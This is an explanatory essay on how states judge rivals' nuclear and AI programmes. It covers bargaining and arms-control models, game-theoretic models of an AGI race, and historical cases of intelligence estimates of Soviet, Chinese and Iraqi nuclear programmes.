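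This may explain why some crises come and go for years. The opponent can watch and wait while the programme is probably at an early stage, prepare for war as its suspicion grows, and relax again if good intelligence arrives in time. Bas and Coe find that war can start because the opponent learns that the programme has reached a late stage, or because it becomes too worried to wait for confirmation. Only the second kind of war can turn out to be mistaken. Much of the difference between crises is due to luck, both in the programme's progress and in when the opponent learns of it.

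Better intelligence reduces the risk of a mistaken war because the opponent can safely wait. However, it can make proliferation or war more or less likely overall, depending partly on whether it makes an enforceable deal possible. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) explains that improved intelligence, sabotage and the ability to attack can discourage some potential proliferators and encourage others. Technical skill can also make a state less likely to get a weapon, because its opponent will attack sooner if the state can build one quickly.

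Bas and Coe assume that success is immediately visible. That is reasonable for a bomb but doubtful for AI, since a laboratory can finish a model and keep it secret. In the example, the programme has a 31 per cent chance of succeeding within four years. If success were invisible, an opponent that had heard nothing would also have to consider that the programme might already have succeeded.

### Why leaders often put off a confrontation

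These models may overstate how willing governments are to fight. Bas and Schub (2017), in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, argue that earlier theories predicted too many wars because they assumed that states could foresee changes in power. In practice, a state has to estimate future changes from its own and its rival's past and present capabilities. In their model, commitment problems still cause wars, but less often.

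Suppose the declining state's chance of winning in the bargaining example might fall from 0.7 to 0.4, but was not certain to. If the rival would take the whole surplus after becoming stronger, the declining state would attack only if it thought the fall was more than about 15 per cent likely. If the rival would leave the surplus to the declining state, the threshold would be about 81 per cent.

Political scientist David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) is about how far ahead leaders look. According to Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), an interview with Edelstein, he asks when states cooperate with rising powers for short-term gain and when they try to constrain them. Cooperation brings benefits now, while the danger may come much later and is hard to judge. A government that sells chips to a rival, for instance, earns revenue this year. Leaders therefore often put off a confrontation,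 even though their cooperation may help the rival grow. The MIT Security Studies Program's summary of the book also highlights this problem.

The decision rule gives a similar result if leaders discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 100 in five years counts as 59 today, and the threshold for acting rises from 40 to 68 per cent. If the loss is ten years away, it counts as 35, and acting is not worthwhile even if the danger is certain. A government that believes AGI is decades away may therefore cooperate with a rival that it would confront if it expected AGI within two years. A new forecast could change its policy even if the rival's programme stayed the same.

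Leaders who delay may learn that the threat was never real, or they may find that the rival has become too strong to stop. They cannot know when they choose whether waiting is a mistake, although historians can tell afterwards.

### How inspection can help an attacker

An agreement to limit a programme could spare both states a war or an arms race, and inspections are the obvious way to enforce it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is that inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival would prefer to use the information against it.

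To illustrate their argument, suppose a region is worth 10 in total and the discount factor is 0.9. War now would be worth 6 to the state that monitors and 2 to its rival, and would destroy the remaining 2. Each year, the rival can try to arm at a cost of 0.2, with an even chance of success. Once armed, it could expect 5 from a war. Without an agreement, the monitoring state would attack at once.

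With an agreement, the monitoring state can reward the rival for not arming with up to 2, which is the value that war would have destroyed. Cheating for a year is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.15 to the rival. But the rival loses the reward if it succeeds, because its new strength will become obvious, or if it fails and the monitoring state notices. If τ is the chance of noticing a failed attempt, the rival will comply when:

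0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5τ) × 2 ≥ 1.15

This requires τ to be at least about 0.28. The states don't need inspectors if satellites and spies can already achieve that. Otherwise, inspections can make up the difference, but they may also make an attack easier. In this example, an agreement becomes impossible if inspections raise the value of war to the monitoring state from 6 to more than about 6.7, because there is then not enough to share out to stop both one state from attacking and the other from expelling the inspectors and racing to arm. As inspections make an attack more attractive, the agreement also needs a higher detection rate.

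If inspections had no such side effect, a deal would always be possible in the model, no matter how quickly the rival could arm. Perfect monitoring would reveal any cheating at once, so the monitoring state would be no worse off than without the agreement. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

The argument has been tested on several periods of negotiation, including the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about one without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to accept them, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks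 of war material were. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

During the Cold War, satellites let each side count the other's missiles in fixed silos without entering its territory. This helped the SALT I talks succeed after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Satellites could miss the mobile launchers covered by the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so that treaty needed inspections. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The negotiators settled on narrower ones. One American idea was a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

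The cases fit the theory well, but there are few of them. Coe and Vaynman also judge how dangerous inspections seemed partly from what officials said during the same negotiations, and an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons may also complain about spies. Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that discussion of arms control tends to focus on technical problems such as monitoring, and he examines the earlier question of why adversaries negotiate at all.

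The same tests can help states design an AI agreement. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyberweapons, which are small and resemble civilian products. A large data centre is more like a warship, though the model inside it is more like a cyberweapon. Inspections would be safer at a civilian site that held no other secrets than at a military laboratory. A neutral inspector could limit its reports to whether each state was complying, provided that both states trusted it to be impartial and to keep out spies. That trust is hard to earn, as the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy.

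### When to offer a deal

Two states may find it easier to agree before they know which of them will be ahead. Suppose they could race for a prize worth 100, and racing would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 40 to each, and both would rather split the prize equally and take 50. If one then learns that it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 80 to it, and it will refuse an equal split. They can still agree, but only if the weaker state accepts 20 or less.

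However, an early offer may lack a credible threat behind it. A government that thinks the danger is 10 per cent likely, and would attack only at 40 per cent, cannot convincingly threaten to attack. Bas and Coe conclude in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018) that states are most likely to agree to stop a nuclear programme when it is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, but not in between. An early agreement rests on the threat of sanctions, and a late one on the threat of immediate conflict. The late agreement must also be more generous, because the state is giving up a more valuable programme. In the middle period, the state with the programme already wants large concessions, but its opponent may not yet be ready to fight.

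If a state expects a generous offer later, it has a reason to refuse a modest one now. It may continue its programme mainly to get the better offer. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how states use unfinished nuclear programmes as bargaining chips. The other side may make concessions if the state threatens to build a weapon but also gives an assurance that it will abandon the option once it receives them. Progress on the programme makes the threat more credible but may make the assurance less credible.

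Generous terms can also tempt the state that offers them to attack. In a longer version of Debs and Monteiro's model, the opponent pays the target in every period for not arming. A preventive war would free the opponent from those payments for as long as it kept the target from arming. An agreement can therefore fail even when both states care a great deal about the future. Arrangements that benefit both sides, such as trade, should be safer in this respect than pure concessions.

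An early AI agreement might limit something that neither country has built yet, with sanctions for cheating. Waiting for clear evidence of danger would make a threat of force more credible, but it might leave very little time to negotiate. If a government would lose little by making an offer even if the danger proved false, it can make the offer while it looks for more evidence. It can start talks before the likelihood of danger reaches the 40 per cent at which an attack makes sense.

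### Why each side may bluff or conceal

A rival that wants a lot in return for stopping its programme has a reason to exaggerate its progress, while one that fears an attack has a reason to hide its progress. Exaggeration and concealment both make the government's reports less useful. If bluffing raises the rate of false warnings from 20 to 60 per cent, a single warning raises the estimate only from 10 to 13 per cent. If concealment instead reduces the rate of correct warnings from 80 to 30 per cent, a report without a warning lowers the estimate from 10 to only 9 per cent, rather than to about 3.

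A rival may also have innocent reasons for secrecy, and a state that overlooks them will read too much into a refusal to allow inspections. Suppose that a state with a hidden programme would refuse 90 per cent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the estimated chance of a hidden programme from 10 to 50 per cent, which is enough to justify an attack in the example. If innocent states fear espionage and refuse 60 per cent of the time, the same refusal raises it only to 14 per cent. According to Coe and Vaynman, senior American officials made this kind of mistake about Iraq. For the same reason, a Chinese or American refusal to open a laboratory would be weak evidence of a secret breakthrough.

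The watching government has secrets to protect as well. It may want to seem readier to attack than it is, so that the rival will accept a deal. But if the rival believes an attack is coming whatever it does, it has no reason to comply, and may hurry to finish or strike first. The government may also hold back evidence of cheating, because publishing it would show the rival how to hide better. But if it keeps the evidence secret, other countries may not believe the accusation, and sanctions will be harder to organise.

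## Mathematical models of a race to advanced AI

A government that watches a rival's AI programme usually has its own and must decide how fast to run it. Building faster may leave less time to make a system safe, and an unsafe system could harm both countries. Several mathematical models describe this trade-off, and their results differ on whether a race is safer when each side knows how advanced the other is.

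### Why knowing a rival's capability can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later researchers have extended. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

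A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how widely teams differ in skill. When μ is high, teams gain relatively little by neglecting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its chance of success is then also just below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore try to overtake if s is greater than Δ ÷ e. With e = 1, a leader 0.8 ahead can choose a safety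 level of 0.8, but one 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. Teams may also not know their own capability, for example because they know their resources but not how hard advanced AI is to build. The table uses the model's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster for two teams in each case.

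| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that does not know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway.

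When μ is 3, the danger doubles if teams know their rival's capability as well as their own. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak. If they know both, even strong teams take large risks when they are close in capability, which happens more often than both being weak. But when μ is 1 and enmity is moderate, knowing both capabilities makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in some situations and keep it secret in others, although they warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

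In this model a team knows a capability exactly or not at all, whereas a government usually has an estimate that may be wrong. Under the model's rule for the leader's safety, with e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.8. This mistake would raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 80 per cent, and the leader would gain nothing because it would have won anyway.

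Now suppose that the leader is only 0.2 ahead but believes that it is 0.8 ahead, which is a missed warning. It chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a follower that knows the truth can overtake it with a safety level just below 0.6. The leader loses the race, and the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent. Knowing how close the follower was would have helped the leader, but it would have doubled the chance of disaster and so made everyone else less safe.

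### When the stronger programme may still lose

The highest score always wins in that model, so a tiny advantage can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Each of two states has a performance level k, which is again its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability:

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

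Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m is the race's "decisiveness". If one state's performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 55 per cent when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same conditions of knowledge as before and find that a race is always at least as safe when states do not know even their own capability as when each knows only its own. Whether knowing each other's capability makes the race safer depends on m.

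Openness leads states to compete less when they discover a wide gap, but to cut safety to get ahead when they discover they are close. In a decisive race, the danger from close rivals can outweigh the benefit. When luck matters more, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and openness reassures weak states that would otherwise gamble. In the main simulation, which has high enmity (0.9) and a μ of 1.44, openness becomes the more dangerous condition when m rises above about 6.

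That ranking is sensitive to how the winner is determined. If the better performer is certain to win, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with the same enmity and μ, give a chance of disaster of about 49 per cent whether or not teams know their rival's capability, so openness again adds almost no risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the danger of a visible, narrow gap between rivals. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave priority to a delayed American satellite project. A US launch failed in December, and the United States reached orbit in January 1958. The example fits the model, but the researchers picked it as an illustration, and fear of Soviet missiles or of losing prestige could also explain the hurry.

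In another version of the model, the loser's safety also matters because both states run dangerous tests during the race. The danger is higher in this version because each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. In the model, a democracy lowers its safety when it races against an autocracy, even though democracies may be more averse to disaster.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, but the model assumes both states know it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when a field is new and high when success requires only improving an existing technology. A government that wrongly believes AI has reached the later stage will take risks that gain it little. Even a government that does not believe this might cut safety because it expects its rival to believe it.

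The size of the gap can matter in other ways. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a follower that is moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A very hostile follower may use it while still behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards of being ahead are large, this pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap.

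### When mutual caution is stable

Other models leave out the distance between rivals and are used to study whether each would slow down if the other did. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AGI.

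When the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. It therefore pays to accelerate if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In that case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c exceeds the gain, the game becomes a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the gain is 2. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

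| Shared cost (c) | Country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Baseline | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 3, a country does best to be cautious if its rival is cautious. But if the rival accelerates, the country does better by accelerating too, however large c is, because it will lose c either way. Its best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to be cautious. With these numbers, it should stay cautious only if it puts that probability above two-thirds. In general, the required probability is the gain from accelerating divided by c, so if c were 20, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

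Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards the same way. But if one country believes c is 3 and knows its rival believes it is 1, it should expect the rival to accelerate and should accelerate too. Their report therefore recommends ways for the United States and China to share information about risks and verify each other's pace.

Repeating the game can also make caution stable. Suppose the countries choose their pace in every round until AGI arrives, and each will accelerate permanently once the other has done so. In rounds without AGI, each earns 2 if both are cautious and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 3. With the earlier payoffs and c = 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game both countries stay cautious if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 50 per cent. Above that,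 too few rounds are likely to remain for the threat of punishment to deter acceleration. A belief that AGI is very near can therefore end cooperation. The threat also works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

Repetition has the opposite effect in another RAND paper, Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts with a game of mutual sabotage, then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. In general, a threat to retaliate in later rounds is a weak deterrent if the other side can first destroy the means of retaliation. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and systems that do not follow their makers'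 intentions.

### Racing despite an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a state in a race to AGI cannot protect itself by waiting to learn more, because it will still suffer if its rival deploys an unsafe system. Outside such a race, waiting normally protects a state from serious mistakes.

Suppose that a safe AGI would be worth 50 to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10. There is an even chance that the system is unsafe, in which case each state loses 100. The state that deploys first can expect:

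0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −35

The state that comes second has an expected payoff of −50. If one of the states is going to deploy, each would rather be the one that does, even though it expects a loss. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the expected payoffs would be −485 for the state that goes first and −500 for the other, so going first would still be better by 15.

AGI would have to be worth at least 120 for the first state to break even with the smaller catastrophe, and at least 1,020 with the larger one. In both cases, a state that fears coming second will deploy once the value passes 20. Tan calls the range between 20 and the break-even value the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens this region because it raises the break-even value but doesn't affect the decision to go first. The damage from a nuclear war, by contrast, does discourage a first strike,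 because a state that holds back can expect to avoid the war.

This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Tan states this assumption and explains that his model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues' single-round game describes a choice made before the race starts. Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back, and that neither state gains or loses anything if both do. Waiting is then better if the chance that the rival deploys is below 70 per cent with the smaller catastrophe, or below 97 per cent with the larger one. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal when the rival might hold back, and even a small chance of restraint can be enough to justify waiting.

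A state's low opinion of its rival's safety work makes the race worse. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and the state believes that its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance, going first reduces its expected loss by 10. That reduction covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would go first even if AGI were worth almost nothing. Such a state becomes more eager to deploy before its rival as its fear of a catastrophe grows.

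Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race as long as it shows that the rival is far from success. If it shows that the rival is about to succeed, it may provoke the state that is behind into a last-minute rush. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits. In the example with the smaller catastrophe, the second state would have to receive about 45 per cent of the value of AGI for the decision to match the two states' joint interest.

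Tan also considers making developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. To be fully effective, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each state would suffer in the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit enough to match global ruin, but a smaller sum would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

### If the other side might not race

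Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the payoffs they think supporters of a race have in mind. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so each side races.

The two philosophers then change the payoffs in two places. They reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it increases several dangers, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear instability. Racing also leaves less time to reduce these dangers. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, and legislation and diplomacy cannot speed up to match.

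They also reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt the winner could dominate everyone else. Dominance might require a very large lead, and competitors could catch up by distilling or stealing the leader's models, or could sabotage its work. With this lower value, a state that raced alone would do no better than if neither side had raced.

On these revised payoffs, racing is better than holding back if the rival races and equally good if the rival holds back, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. Restraint is justified only if cooperation brings extra benefits, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it would. If those benefits raised the payoff from mutual restraint to 4, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

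They add that a state's own choice affects how likely its rival is to race. If the state races, its rival may conclude that it must race too, so a government that treats a race as inevitable may help to cause one. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, partly because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival.

### Which results survive different assumptions

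Researchers chose the payoffs in all these models. No data exist from which to calculate the value of reaching AGI first or the harm from losing control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters. Tan places the current American and Chinese race inside the suicide region, but he does not estimate the values that would put it there.

The most robust result is that states take greater risks when winning is worth much more than losing. It holds whether the difference comes from enmity, a larger reward for the first state or a small share for the second. If Fearon is right that AGI would gain a state little against a nuclear power, the pressure to race is weaker than several of these models assume. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second and benefiting from the leader's work might even be better. In their model, that would remove the reason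 to accelerate.

The risk of a shared catastrophe restrains a state only if its own choice affects that risk. In the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu, a state that cuts safety makes its own victory more dangerous, so it has a reason to keep some safety. In Tan's basic model, the two systems are equally likely to fail and one of them will certainly be deployed, so neither state's choice changes the risk. Warnings about the dangers of AI may therefore do little to slow a government that is sure its rival will go ahead, but they could have a large effect on one that thinks its rival might stop.

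The effect of information is less certain. In most of the models, evidence that a rival is close increases the danger and evidence that the rival is far behind reduces it, but strong enmity can reverse this. Whether openness is safer overall depends on enmity, how much skill varies and how much luck affects the result. Most of the models also leave out spying, bluffing and voluntary disclosure, so they are a poor guide to what a government should reveal about its own programme.

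The recent mathematical models depend more on what a government expects its rival to do than on the size of the rival's lead. The government can learn something about the lead by testing the rival's AI systems, but those tests will not show whether the rival would slow down if the government did.

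## What happened when states judged rivals' nuclear programmes

Since the 1940s, several governments have had to estimate how close a rival was to nuclear weapons, then decide whether to attack, negotiate or accept the result. Historians can now compare many of those estimates with what the rival was doing.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had issued a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traced the mistake through the agency's records. In October 1946 the analysts had very little evidence and expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next three years they narrowed their estimate towards 1953, the end of that range furthest from the actual date.

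The main reason was that the analysts assumed difficulty obtaining and processing uranium was holding the programme back. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, the United States and Britain had taken control of the best sources elsewhere, and Western governments restricted exports of processing equipment. But the Soviets were mining low-grade ore in the Ural Mountains, which was good enough for their purposes.

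Early evidence against the assumption came from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was making extremely pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. Analysts calculated from the quantities that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviets would have used up their estimated ore supply in less than four years. The analysts trusted the geological surveys and concluded in June 1947 that the Soviets probably had nothing bigger than a small pilot reactor.

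The June report's worst case assumed that the Soviets had reached the point where the Americans stood in December 1942 and would advance at the same speed, in which case they could have a bomb by January 1950. The Soviets tested one about five months before that, so the worst case was much closer than the later "most probable" date. Even the worst case made too little allowance for the advantages of coming second. The Soviets knew that a bomb would work, and they had American publications, German scientists and stolen secrets.

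Later evidence did little to change the estimates. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a 1948 document reproduced by Atomic Archive, shows that analysts had heard that the highest Soviet leaders were seriously concerned about slow progress. That may have been true, but a leader's impatience is poor evidence of how far a programme still has to go. A joint estimate of July 1949, published by the National Security Archive, a research centre that collects declassified documents, mentions signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium, but says the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract.

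Steury offers several explanations. Most of the analysts were scientists, who may have trusted geological data more than reports from spies. They were also busy with other crises. Their office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to atomic energy. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues instead that American intelligence on Germany's wartime programme succeeded because one general controlled the whole effort, and that the later work on the Soviet Union lacked that central control.

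Some people outside the CIA made worse estimates. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, records that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build a bomb, and that President Truman thought they might never succeed. The CIA's analysts did better on Soviet behaviour. They consistently judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, and Steury considers them correct.

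### The debate about striking first

The Soviet test hastened the end of an American advantage that officials had expected to last several more years. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way missions.

American officers discussed preventive war from 1945 onwards, though Gentile notes that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his speech. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the main American strategy paper of 1950 listed war as one of four possible courses but recommended a military build-up. In 1954 a study group working for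 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, raised the possibility of deliberately provoking a war while the United States was still far ahead. Later that year President Eisenhower approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), argued that such ideas were more common and more serious than people later remembered. He also argued that the changing balance affected decisions short of war. American leaders avoided a wider conflict in 1950 and 1951, while they felt weak, and were readier to expand the Korean War by 1953, after the build-up. This effect is harder to prove than a plan of attack would be, because a new president had also taken office.

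The American lead in atomic bombs was less useful than it looked. In May 1949 a committee advising the Joint Chiefs reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have invaded western Europe in response. The United States had a chance to act before the Soviet Union caught up, but a war would have been extremely destructive and might not have ended the rivalry.

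In August 1953 the Soviets surprised the United States again by testing a thermonuclear weapon, about nine months after the first American test, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts. With missiles, American analysts overestimated the Soviets instead. After Sputnik, they estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962, based mostly on what Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this overestimate by boasting, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 election campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was apparently four.

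This false alarm helped cause an arms build-up instead of an attack. The United States deployed about a thousand new land-based missiles. Khrushchev's bluff had made his rival stronger, and many historians think the resulting Soviet weakness was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

### China before its first test

American officials knew by 1960 that China was trying to build a bomb, but they knew little about how. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct what those officials believed and considered doing. Analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would contain plutonium, like the first bombs of the other nuclear powers. In December 1960 they thought a test was most likely in 1963.

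China was in fact enriching uranium. It had begun building an enrichment plant at Lanzhou in 1958, and American intelligence had photographs of the site by 1959. In 1963, American arms control officials calculated that the building could hold about 1,800 compressor stages, far fewer than the 4,000 they thought weapons-grade uranium required. The plant was then months from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Taiwan's intelligence service believed that it was already operating, but nobody in Washington seems to have given the report any weight. American analysts had also mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one.

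This error led them to forecast the wrong date. In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur in western China, and analysts reported that the test site could be ready within two months. They still expected no test until 1965, because they calculated that Baotou could not have made enough plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, disagreed. He doubted the Chinese would put up the tower unless a test was close, and an agent had reported that Premier Zhou Enlai had told Mali's leader to expect one in October. On 15 October the CIA's scientists withdrew their argument about plutonium and predicted a test within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day, and the debris showed it contained uranium.

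Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb long before anyone analysed what it would change. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. In April the Joint Chiefs described possible measures, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by Taiwan's forces, air raids and the use of a small nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, thought open force was unrealistic, although he expected it to work better with Soviet approval. American officials sounded out Soviet leaders in 1963 and 1964 and found them uninterested.

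Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then studied the consequences in detail and argued in October 1963 that China would remain cautious after it had a bomb. In April 1964 he considered four ways to attack China's nuclear plants. An American air attack would need a large number of flights. Taiwan lacked the aircraft for its own raid, and there were no agents in China able to carry out an attack. A hundred commandos from Taiwan could damage a plant but not completely destroy it. Even a successful attack might delay China by only four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. China could also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

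Johnson's study correctly warned that American intelligence might have missed some of the targets. He thought the Lanzhou plant might never be finished, but it had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January. He considered a commando raid on Baotou possible, but it would have left Lanzhou, which made the bomb's fuel, untouched.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test go ahead. The advisers disagreed with some analysts about the date, but none of them doubted that a Chinese bomb was coming, and the government still chose not to attack. Robert Johnson had given it reasons to expect less harm from the bomb and less benefit from an attack, although Burr and Richelson could not establish how much of his work the president had read. The president also wanted to avoid war with China and was campaigning for re-election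 as the candidate of peace.

China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not start attacking its neighbours. Burr and Richelson conclude that a raid would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, but restraint also had a drawback. One argument for a raid was that it would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

### Iraq from 1981 to 2003

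Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq had fought in two wars against Israel, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs". However, France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and international inspectors monitored it, so using it for weapons should have been difficult. The attack destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

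In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. On her account, the raid delayed Iraq's efforts to make plutonium in a reactor but made its leaders more determined to get a bomb. Iraq's scientists had to enrich uranium instead, which was slower and harder, and they did it inefficiently. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

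Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. Saddam was already interested in nuclear weapons, and the war with Iran gave him another reason to want them. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is strongest on how the programme's size and secrecy changed, and it seriously weakens the claim that the raid ended the danger.

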